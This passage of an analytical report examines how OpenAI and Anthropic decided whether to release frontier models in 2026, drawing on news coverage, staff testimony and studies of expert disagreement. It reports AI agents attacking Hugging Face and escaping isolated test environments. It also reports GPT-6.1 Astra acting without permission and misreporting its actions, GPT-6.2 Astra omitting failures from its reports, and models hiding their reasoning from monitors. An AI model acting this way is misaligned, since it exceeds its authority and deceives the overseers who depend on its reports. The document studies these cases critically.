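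OpenAI paused training for two weeks for a separate reason, its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, which did not involve Astra. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were advancing faster than safety and alignment. He also told a journalist that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

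Four days earlier, Anthropic had taken the opposite position. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Anthropic said a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Yet in the same month, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It was apparently less sure how its models would behave, but still as confident that it could contain them.

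Axios noted that the companies seemed to have swapped places, as Anthropic had usually been the more cautious in public. But the companies had different evidence, so their decisions are not a natural experiment in how developers weigh the same danger. OpenAI's agents had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's had gained access to outside systems after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet, which is a failure of staff procedure as much as of the model. A committee that saw only the OpenAI incident would have more reason to distrust its containment than one that saw only the Anthropic incident.

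OpenAI and Anthropic also differed less in practice than in their statements. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. Anthropic released some models first to selected partners, and neither company stopped development. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, welcomed the pause and argued that pacing means giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that takes. By her test, the length of the pause matters less than whether OpenAI had met its standard when the pause ended, which only OpenAI could judge.

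### September 2026: OpenAI clears GPT-6 Astra

By 1 September OpenAI had much stronger evidence of what Astra could do. The model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Staff suspected that the problems had leaked into its training data, so they built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer when the browser opened a web page. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

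In the same announcement the company judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. This was harder to support than a claim that a model can attack, which one successful attack proves, because no number of refusals proves that a model never will. In one test, staff set traps to see whether a model stuck on a hacking problem would attack the surrounding test system instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in more than half of the hardest cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed the trap after the Hugging Face attack and did not train Astra on it, so it was a fair test of whether good conduct carried over to a new situation. But the trap covered only two planted services in one unusual kind of task.

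Astra behaved less well in OpenAI's tests of more ordinary settings. When it met a barrier such as a refused login in simulated office work, it tried to get round the barrier in 19 per cent of runs, compared with 64 per cent for Sol. In another set of deliberately difficult workplace tasks, with the instructions that users get by default, Astra did something harmful and unintended, such as making an unauthorised purchase or leaking data, in 3 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for Sol. However, the British AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

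Most of OpenAI's figures compare Astra with Sol, but improving on Sol does not necessarily make Astra safe enough. If, hypothetically, a new model misbehaved half as often as the last but its greater capability made each lapse three times as damaging, the expected harm would rise by half. OpenAI responded to this problem by adding protections outside the model, including monitors that stop suspicious activity while customers use it, and accepted that these would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

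OpenAI released Astra in stages rather than holding it for longer, restricting it to vetted users or releasing it to everyone at once. A limited set of customers got access on 3 September, and more got it over the following days. Only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI released the model even though Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

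OpenAI's stated reason for releasing GPT-6 Astra was that the safeguards met its own standard. At the launch, though, executives talked at length about benefits, which the Safety Advisory Group's criteria leave out. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, Bensinger (2026) repeats company examples, including the claim that Astra cut the time needed to research a cat-sitter from 30 minutes to under five and a half, and adds that OpenAI was scrambling to win back business customers from Anthropic. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more restrained at the same briefing and warned that progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment.

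### What the board committee did

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had the power to stop these releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, said that the company's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware confirmed this, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. The agreements also let him attend the company's board meetings and see all its safety information, although he sits only on the board of the non-profit foundation that supervises the company. The campaign group Not For Private Gain is more doubtful, writing that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval.

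The committee's verdict on Astra is hard to find. Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, says that the committee has the last word on new models, including Astra. OpenAI did not mention the committee in its announcements of 7 August and 1 September or in its safety overview of 3 September. Kolter had made no public comment on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked about his views. The company's framework lets the chief executive approve a release unless the board intervenes, so "the last word" may mean only that the committee did not object. These sources do not show whether the committee examined the evidence for days and approved the release, or received a briefing and let it go ahead.

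The week after the release, OpenAI's foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He helped invent the method of training models on human feedback and later worked on the US government's evaluations of frontier models. On joining, he wrote publicly that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He disagreed with the optimism of OpenAI's launch, but he joined too late to take part in clearing Astra.

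### GPT-6.1 Astra: the model OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In internal tests, the model had become more persistent and less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for giving up when a task gets difficult, but worse at staying within the limits users set. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it sometimes carried on without asking permission, or turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done.

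On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users. In a statement carried by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, she described a trade-off between keeping within scope and avoiding laziness.

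On 28 September OpenAI decided against a model that was better at finishing its work, which is among the clearest cases of conflicting criteria in the public record. The persistence that gets an agent past obstacles also leads it to exceed its limits, and Jain's team had to decide how much of that risk to accept. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reports that Jain told reporters early in September that models should "know your bounds" but that it can be complicated to draw the line.

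With this decision, OpenAI also kept the promise it had made after GPT-4o. In 2025 the company had mostly tracked behavioral problems without letting them block a launch. This time it stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model, shortly before its planned release because of deception and overreach.

Several news organisations reported the decision, but nearly all of them relied on the Wall Street Journal's original story and Jain's statements, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. They also differ on what OpenAI decided. Associated Press (2026) called it a delay, while others wrote that the company had shelved or scrapped the release. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI would investigate what caused the regression and keep refining the underlying model, which fits either description.

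On 20 September, eight days before the decision, a different research model that was supposed to be working offline found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes but that the run continued for about two and a half hours more. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for a second time. The incident was not evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra, but it may have made executives less willing to release a model that tended to exceed its instructions.

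### GPT-6.2 Astra: the model OpenAI released

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In the newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz quotes the system card's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. For example, it might tell a user that a job is finished without mentioning that part of it failed. Staff also found that the model had become easier to trick into breaking its rules, so they adjusted what it refuses.

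OpenAI released the model with broader monitoring than before, and limited the version with the fewest restrictions on hacking to a small group it had separately approved. The company justified the model on quality and price. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also charged customers 20 per cent less for each unit of text.

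| | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping within limits | Below OpenAI's standard; sometimes acted without permission | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests |
| Reporting to users | Below OpenAI's standard; sometimes misreported its actions | Likelier than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles |
| Improvement | More persistent on difficult tasks | Better professional work at lower cost |
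| Decision | Held back, 28 September | Released, 17 November |

Both models were less honest with users about their own work than GPT-6 Astra was. OpenAI released both, so it must allow new models to regress on some measures of conduct, but it has not said by how much.

The most natural explanation is that scope made the difference. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on both scope and reporting, while GPT-6.2 Astra regressed only on reporting, so OpenAI may tolerate weak reporting in a model that otherwise stays within its limits. That would be sensible, because an agent that exceeds its authority can do damage before anyone reads its report, but poor reporting also makes every other fault harder to catch.

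The size of the regression could explain the decisions just as well. A model that fails to mention an obstacle slightly more often is less worrying than one that regularly misstates what it did, though both count as worse reporting. Jain gave no scores in the statements that news organisations quoted, so nobody outside OpenAI can compare the two models on the same test. Because of the new monitoring, reviewers may also have accepted conduct from GPT-6.2 Astra that they had rejected in GPT-6.1 Astra. In that case they would have lowered the standard for the model itself but not for the whole system.

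It is also unclear what options OpenAI considered for GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had released GPT-6 Astra in stages and could presumably have offered its successor to a few customers under close supervision. It did sell a smaller model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, since it later carried that model's prices over to GPT-6.2 Sol. Perhaps a limited release would have made little sense for a fault that affects ordinary users doing ordinary work. A company can restrict a model with dangerous hacking skills to users it trusts, but that restriction doesn't protect those users from a model that misreports what it has done.

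Comparing each model with the last one released can hide a gradual decline. If every version omitted obstacles 10 per cent more often than the one before, each step would look tolerable, but after seven releases the rate would have nearly doubled (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). One small regression in November is not a trend, but Mowshowitz argues that even unchanged scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models become more capable.

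Timing might explain both decisions, but it is weak evidence about either. OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its president was due at a White House meeting on AI and Altman was due to address the company's developer conference. Altman had been calling for a slowdown, so publicly holding back a model suited the company that week. By November the company was under pressure to release. Bloomberg (2026) points out that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic sold shares to the public, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If this timing is grounds for suspecting that competition eased the release, the earlier timing is also grounds for suspecting that publicity helped the decision to hold back.

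## Staff testimony and records of commercial pressure

Release dates can't show whether competition made OpenAI more willing to release a model. People who work at the developers are better placed to know, and in the autumn of 2026 many of them spoke to journalists or went public. Much of their testimony is anonymous or comes from people who have fallen out with an employer.

### What employees told Axios

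*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article of 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. People are also debating a middle course, in which a developer would keep its frontier models for its own use and give outsiders only limited access through products for science, mathematics or business.

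The sources gave technical reasons for their doubts. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests, also rewards cheating that goes undetected, and more capable models are better at cheating undetected. They said the most advanced internal models had also shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If that is right, the other safety evidence is weaker too, because reviewers use a model's written reasoning to judge whether its good behaviour in tests is genuine.

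There is less evidence for the claim about profit. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Their fear about profit concerns future decisions, so an account of a meeting in which an executive overruled a safety objection to protect sales would be much stronger evidence.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Neither company disputed in its reply that employees have these doubts.

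Anthropic's spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were internal. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports that researchers also see risks in internal testing and use. Withholding a model keeps it from malicious customers, but it can still run on the developer's own computers, where it may have more access and fewer outsiders watching it.

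A developer can still get commercial value from a model it withholds. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff make heavy use of an unreleased model, which the company calls Model 2, for programming and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it and explained that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to release. The decision to withhold Model 2 is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic made a sacrifice for safety.

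### How many employees share these fears

Mills's two dozen sources can't show how common a view is, because journalists look for people with something to tell and contented employees seldom contact them. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* gives a broader picture. Counts of its signatories range from 1,171 to the "nearly 1,400" reported by KEYT, a Californian television station. Jasmine Wang, who signed it while at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier developers, according to a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Her guess implies a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. Mills's sources would be about 0.2 per cent of that workforce if all of them were current employees, but some were not.

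The letter's signatures don't reliably show how many staff worry about releases. A signer may want governments to build tools for slowing AI development and still think that today's models are safe to release, and staff who do worry may not have signed, out of caution or because they distrust governments. An anonymous survey of all staff, published with its response rate, would give a much better figure.

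Testimony also conflicts about who is worried. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their wording for the press but express fear in private. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with the complaint that executives are out of touch, unless the people making that complaint have different executives in mind. If Marks and Coxon are right, executives and worried staff largely agree about the danger but disagree about what a company should do when its rivals will keep developing AI.

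Worried employees are worth listening to on what the models can do. According to Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026), developers work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on later ones months ahead. But the employees' number and seniority don't make them right, and nobody has a record of successfully predicting AI catastrophes. When Mikita Balesni, then at OpenAI, put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 10 per cent, he was giving an informed judgement, but a colleague with the same access could have given 0.1 per cent.

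Past warnings are seldom conclusive. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) relays five people's account that OpenAI staff raised concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in 2022. The launch made OpenAI famous, but that doesn't show the concerns were unfounded, since a warning about a risk can be sound even if the harm never occurs.

### Earlier conflicts at OpenAI

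In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. It did not name an unsafe model as the reason. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that he regained his board seat the following March, and that Microsoft, the company's largest investor, received a non-voting observer role on the board. The directors most opposed to him left. Later in 2024 OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee that Kolter now chairs, which formally gives it a more specialised check on releases than it had in 2023. But the crisis gives reason to doubt how effective formal powers are when staff, investors and customers all oppose their use.

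Several of OpenAI's safety researchers left over the following months. Jan Leike, who had led its work on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had come second to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). By August, Fortune (2024) had named ten researchers who had left, including Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

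TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that its research leaders on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, people in several existing teams now do the work, but the accounts differ on whether those people still count as a team.

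In 2025, after the second head of Preparedness in under a year moved to another role, a spokesperson had already described the work as spread across several teams, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The next head, Dylan Scandinaro, joined from Anthropic in February 2026 and by August had moved to work on the dangers of self-improving AI. OpenAI had also disbanded a seven-person team responsible for promoting its mission, as Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

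There is a reasonable case for the change, because specialists who sit beside the engineers may catch problems sooner than a separate department whose warnings other teams can ignore. The drawback is that no single group sees every risk or is responsible for the whole assessment. OpenAI described the change as streamlining. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which makes a commercial motive plausible but doesn't establish one. About a week after the reported breakup, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, so the new arrangement could still produce an unwelcome finding.

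### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Wang, Balesni and Tomek Korbak on 1 October 2026, the date given in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Balesni and Korbak had led an influential paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning to see what it intends. All three had pressed the company to preserve this practice.

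The fullest account is in The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called that report confused, and the company began investigating the leak. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher. Greenblatt, who was then at the non-profit Redwood Research and had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, denies leaking anything to The Information.

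OpenAI maintains that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints a note in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation found a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers had published. The leaders said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and declined to give details because they keep employment matters private.

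All three researchers dispute this. They deny sharing confidential information outside the company and told the Journal they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. In a post carried by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although he was the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access to it, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself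 wasn't the problem, which leaves the reason for Wang's dismissal unclear.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true, since a company may enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Leaks of model designs are a serious commercial concern, and Anthropic, too, lets its staff share most things with METR's researchers but not model architectures. But the three were worried about those architectures, because some new designs make a model's reasoning harder to read. A rule that protects trade secrets can therefore also unintentionally stop people from discussing whether a model is safe.

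The dismissals may affect later release decisions whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has a grievance, but some employees have probably become more careful. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the researchers' letter, in which they urged OpenAI to set clear rules on how employees may work with safety organisations and to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company.

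OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz observed that it would have said so whether or not it meant it, and that only actions involving some sacrifice by the company could reassure its staff. OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors only partly meet that test, since NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found them narrower than Altman's promise.

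### How incentives could sway judgement without bad faith

Staff often describe commercial pressure in general terms. Tech Brew (2026) quotes Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February, on constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". It also reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. Neither complaint is about a model's test results. To judge whether pressure affects releases, it helps to consider the specific ways an honest reviewer's verdict could shift.

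Deadlines are the best-documented form of commercial pressure. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, April 2025) cited eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing who said that staff and outside groups now had days for checks that had once taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and some had less than a week with o3. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. METR said publicly at the time that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short period.

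A shorter test can change the verdict of a reviewer who reasons perfectly. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model has a dangerous ability which testers would take 60 days to discover on average, and that they are equally likely to discover it on any day. The chance that they find it within t days is

1 − e^(−t/60)

which gives about 10 per cent after six days and 95 per cent after 180. A clean result after 180 days therefore divides the odds of danger by about 20, and a clean result after six days divides them by only 1.1. OpenAI's reply would answer this objection if automation had made testing about 30 times as fast. It may have done so for standard question sets, but probably not for experts who have to think of new attacks. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities had come to light only two months into testing.

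David Robinson made a similar criticism under his own name. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. After resigning, he wrote in the Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care, according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson's role makes him a strong witness to the pace of work, but his conclusion that it was too fast is still a judgement.

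Equity is harder to assess. Employees who own shares gain when a release succeeds but bear only part of the harm when it goes badly. Speaking out can also cost them money. Coxon told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he resigned from Anthropic after four months, before his shares vested at six, and no longer gained from a higher valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024, gave up equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth rather than sign an agreement that would have stopped him criticising the company.

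Such cases show what it can cost to leave and speak freely. They don't show that owning shares changed the judgement of people who stayed, though it may have done so without their noticing. Marks finds senior employees the most worried, although they usually own the most shares, which counts against the simplest version of the theory, that owning shares makes people less worried. If shares matter, they may do more to keep worried people working on the next model than to persuade them that it is safe.

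A company's collective opinion could change without anybody changing their mind if staff who worry about releases leave at a higher rate than their colleagues. For example, a company might have 100 staff, 40 of whom are worried. If a quarter of the worried staff and 5 per cent of the others leave each year, and the company replaces nobody, about 23 worried and 54 unworried people remain after two years. The worried share falls from 40 to 29 per cent. Recruitment could reverse this fall or make it larger.

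Worried staff have left OpenAI. Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for change but found this nearly impossible at the company's pace, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, and Johannes Heidecke, the former head of safety systems, have also left. But people leave for many reasons. TNW relays a count of twelve executives who left OpenAI in 2026, several of them from the commercial side. Nobody has published figures comparing departures among worried and unworried staff, so the effect on those who remain is unknown.

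The evidence that **dependence on colleagues** discourages objections is indirect. A reviewer who objects to a launch criticizes the work of people she will need for her next project, and perhaps for her next job. The dismissals probably made this dependence more obvious at OpenAI, and the staff's revolt in 2023 showed how fast a workforce can unite behind a leader. But OpenAI also tolerated much public dissent. Before his dismissal, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Evidence that someone kept quiet in a release meeting would have to come from that person, and the named witnesses mostly describe a general climate.

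When a test is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, and the record shows a change. The GPT-4o update went ahead in 2025 despite testers' unease, but an unresolved doubt was enough to delay Astra in 2026. Robinson complains that under what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", in which it releases a system and strengthens the safeguards as problems emerge, the burden still usually falls on those who expect harm. A commercial deadline makes that burden heavier because it leaves them less time to find the proof.

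### Decisions that cost the companies something

OpenAI's decisions to delay Astra and withhold GPT-6.1 Astra show that profit does not always win. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause, in August, was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that it had "incurred great cost", but gave no total. Experts put the cost of the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack at between $4 million and $15 million. TNW reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, or about $4.6 million an hour, so that computing cost roughly one to three hours of revenue. The delayed training and extra monitoring must have cost far more, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

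Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview is a less clear example of commercial sacrifice. When it announced the model, the company said it was very expensive to run and that it was working to make it more efficient before any general release. Safety may have been the main reason for the restriction, but for a time the decision cost Anthropic less than restricting a cheap model that customers were ready to buy would have.

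Executives have also asked for a slower pace. Pachocki wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The same article describes other executives and researchers who, like Amodei, want outside restraint on the whole field. These appeals are evidence that the people in charge take the danger seriously, but also that competition limits what each company will do alone. Marks likewise wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

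Caution can also be good for business. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort not to release misaligned models, and that more of its researchers would have left without the August pause. A company has a business reason to slow down when its most valuable employees are worried, so neither a costly delay nor a quick launch proves whether safety outweighed money.

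According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026), Amodei promised after Anthropic's shares began trading that the company would not train or release models faster until it was confident they were safe, and that it would not yield to pressure from business or politicians. Freedman expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify internally that its models are aligned.

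## Experiments on shared evidence and records from other industries

Witnesses inside OpenAI and Anthropic saw different models, incidents and meetings, so their disagreements don't show how much people disagree about the same evidence. Researchers in other fields have tested this by giving many experts the same data and question.

### One dataset, many analysts

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams with 61 analysts whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Every team received the same records, covering 2,053 players, 3,147 referees and 146,028 player-referee pairs, and chose its own statistical method.

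The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 1.31 means that the odds of a red card are 31 per cent higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

That range makes the disagreement look wider than it was. The team with the highest estimate could not rule out values from 0.11 to 78.66, and 26 of the 29 estimates fell between 0.89 and 1.48. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Most teams therefore roughly agreed on the size of the effect but disagreed about whether the evidence was strong enough to conclude that the effect existed.

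Expertise explained little of this variation. Among the more expert teams, 78 per cent found a significant effect, against 68 per cent of the others, and estimates varied about equally within both groups. Other analysts rated each method before they knew its result, and the highly rated methods gave much the same estimates as the rest. The team leaders' initial beliefs did not predict what their teams would find. The more obvious source of variation was the choice of other facts to account for, such as a player's position or league. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations.

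Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the data and argued that the results varied because the teams had understood the question differently. A precise question, they argued, brings the results into a narrow range. Anthropic had the same problem with its survey of 16 staff, some of whom apparently had a different threshold in mind.

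A more precise question may not always be enough to produce agreement. In another study, by Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022), 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Some teams drew more than one conclusion, for a total of 89. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that the data could not test it. Neither the teams' competence nor their prior preferences explained the differences.

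Brain imaging gave a similar result. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) sent 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making gambling decisions and asked them nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular brain regions. *The Failure of Blobology*, a critical commentary on the study, lists the share of teams that answered yes to each question. The share was 84 per cent on one question and about 6 per cent on several others, so most teams agreed on those. On the first question it was 37 per cent, so two teams picked at random would contradict each other about 47 per cent of the time (2 × 0.37 × 0.63).

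In a later study of a different brain-scanning method, *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (2025), 38 teams tested seven hypotheses about groups of people. At least 80 per cent of the teams agreed on five of the hypotheses, and agreement was lower where earlier research was weak or inconsistent. Tests of whether a frontier model would sabotage its developer have almost no earlier research to draw on.

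These studies apply most directly to the staff who turn raw test results into a capability finding. Honest, competent people can reach different findings from the same logs, and a release committee usually sees only one team's version. If a journal had published the work of only one team from the football study, chosen at random, readers would have had a 69 per cent chance of learning that the effect was significant and a 31 per cent chance of learning that it was not. Either way, they would not have seen that other teams disagreed.

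Unlike AI developers, the analysts had no stake in the answer, and the organisers would publish it whatever it was. They also took up to 20 months and never had to act on their findings. The studies measure how much judgement varies without commercial pressure, so they can't be used to estimate how much that pressure adds.

### Safety researchers judging the same proposals

The nearest equivalent in AI safety is a study of research proposals. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions, and four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

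Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched a colleague's 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, researchers agreed with the two colleagues from the other pair 49 per cent of the time, so talking did not help overall. Agreement reached 68 per cent only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons.

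The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. Estimated human agreement on these pairs is 77 per cent. A stricter method, which counts only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83 per cent but covers 50 of the 92. Both figures are for fairly clear cases, and a release decision that divides a safety committee is unlikely to be a clear case.

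Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and used an AI model to classify why the researchers had disagreed.

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weighting of importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
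| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

This is rare direct evidence on how often weighting matters. Weighting caused about as many disagreements as expectations did, and it played a larger part than in the published disputes over risk reports, whose reviewers seldom had to trade one merit against another. More than a third of the disagreements came from misreading, poor writing, ignorance of earlier work or an unclear task, and a company could remove many of these with little effort before its committee met.

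The comparison has limits. Preferring the weaker proposal harms nobody, and all ten judges came from two organisations in the same field. None was an executive or director. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. One reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

AI models did worse than the researchers. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time, and the other models scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. This is a reason for caution about using models to judge safety arguments, as Anthropic did when it had Claude review its Risk Report. However, checking a draft against internal records is a different skill from choosing between research ideas.

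### A rehearsed deployment decision

The person who approves a release may not understand its safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that staff who are short of time and use AI to write can produce a coherent safety case that nobody properly understands. They want the decision-maker to state in writing what they do and don't understand, and whether the decision depends on the gaps.

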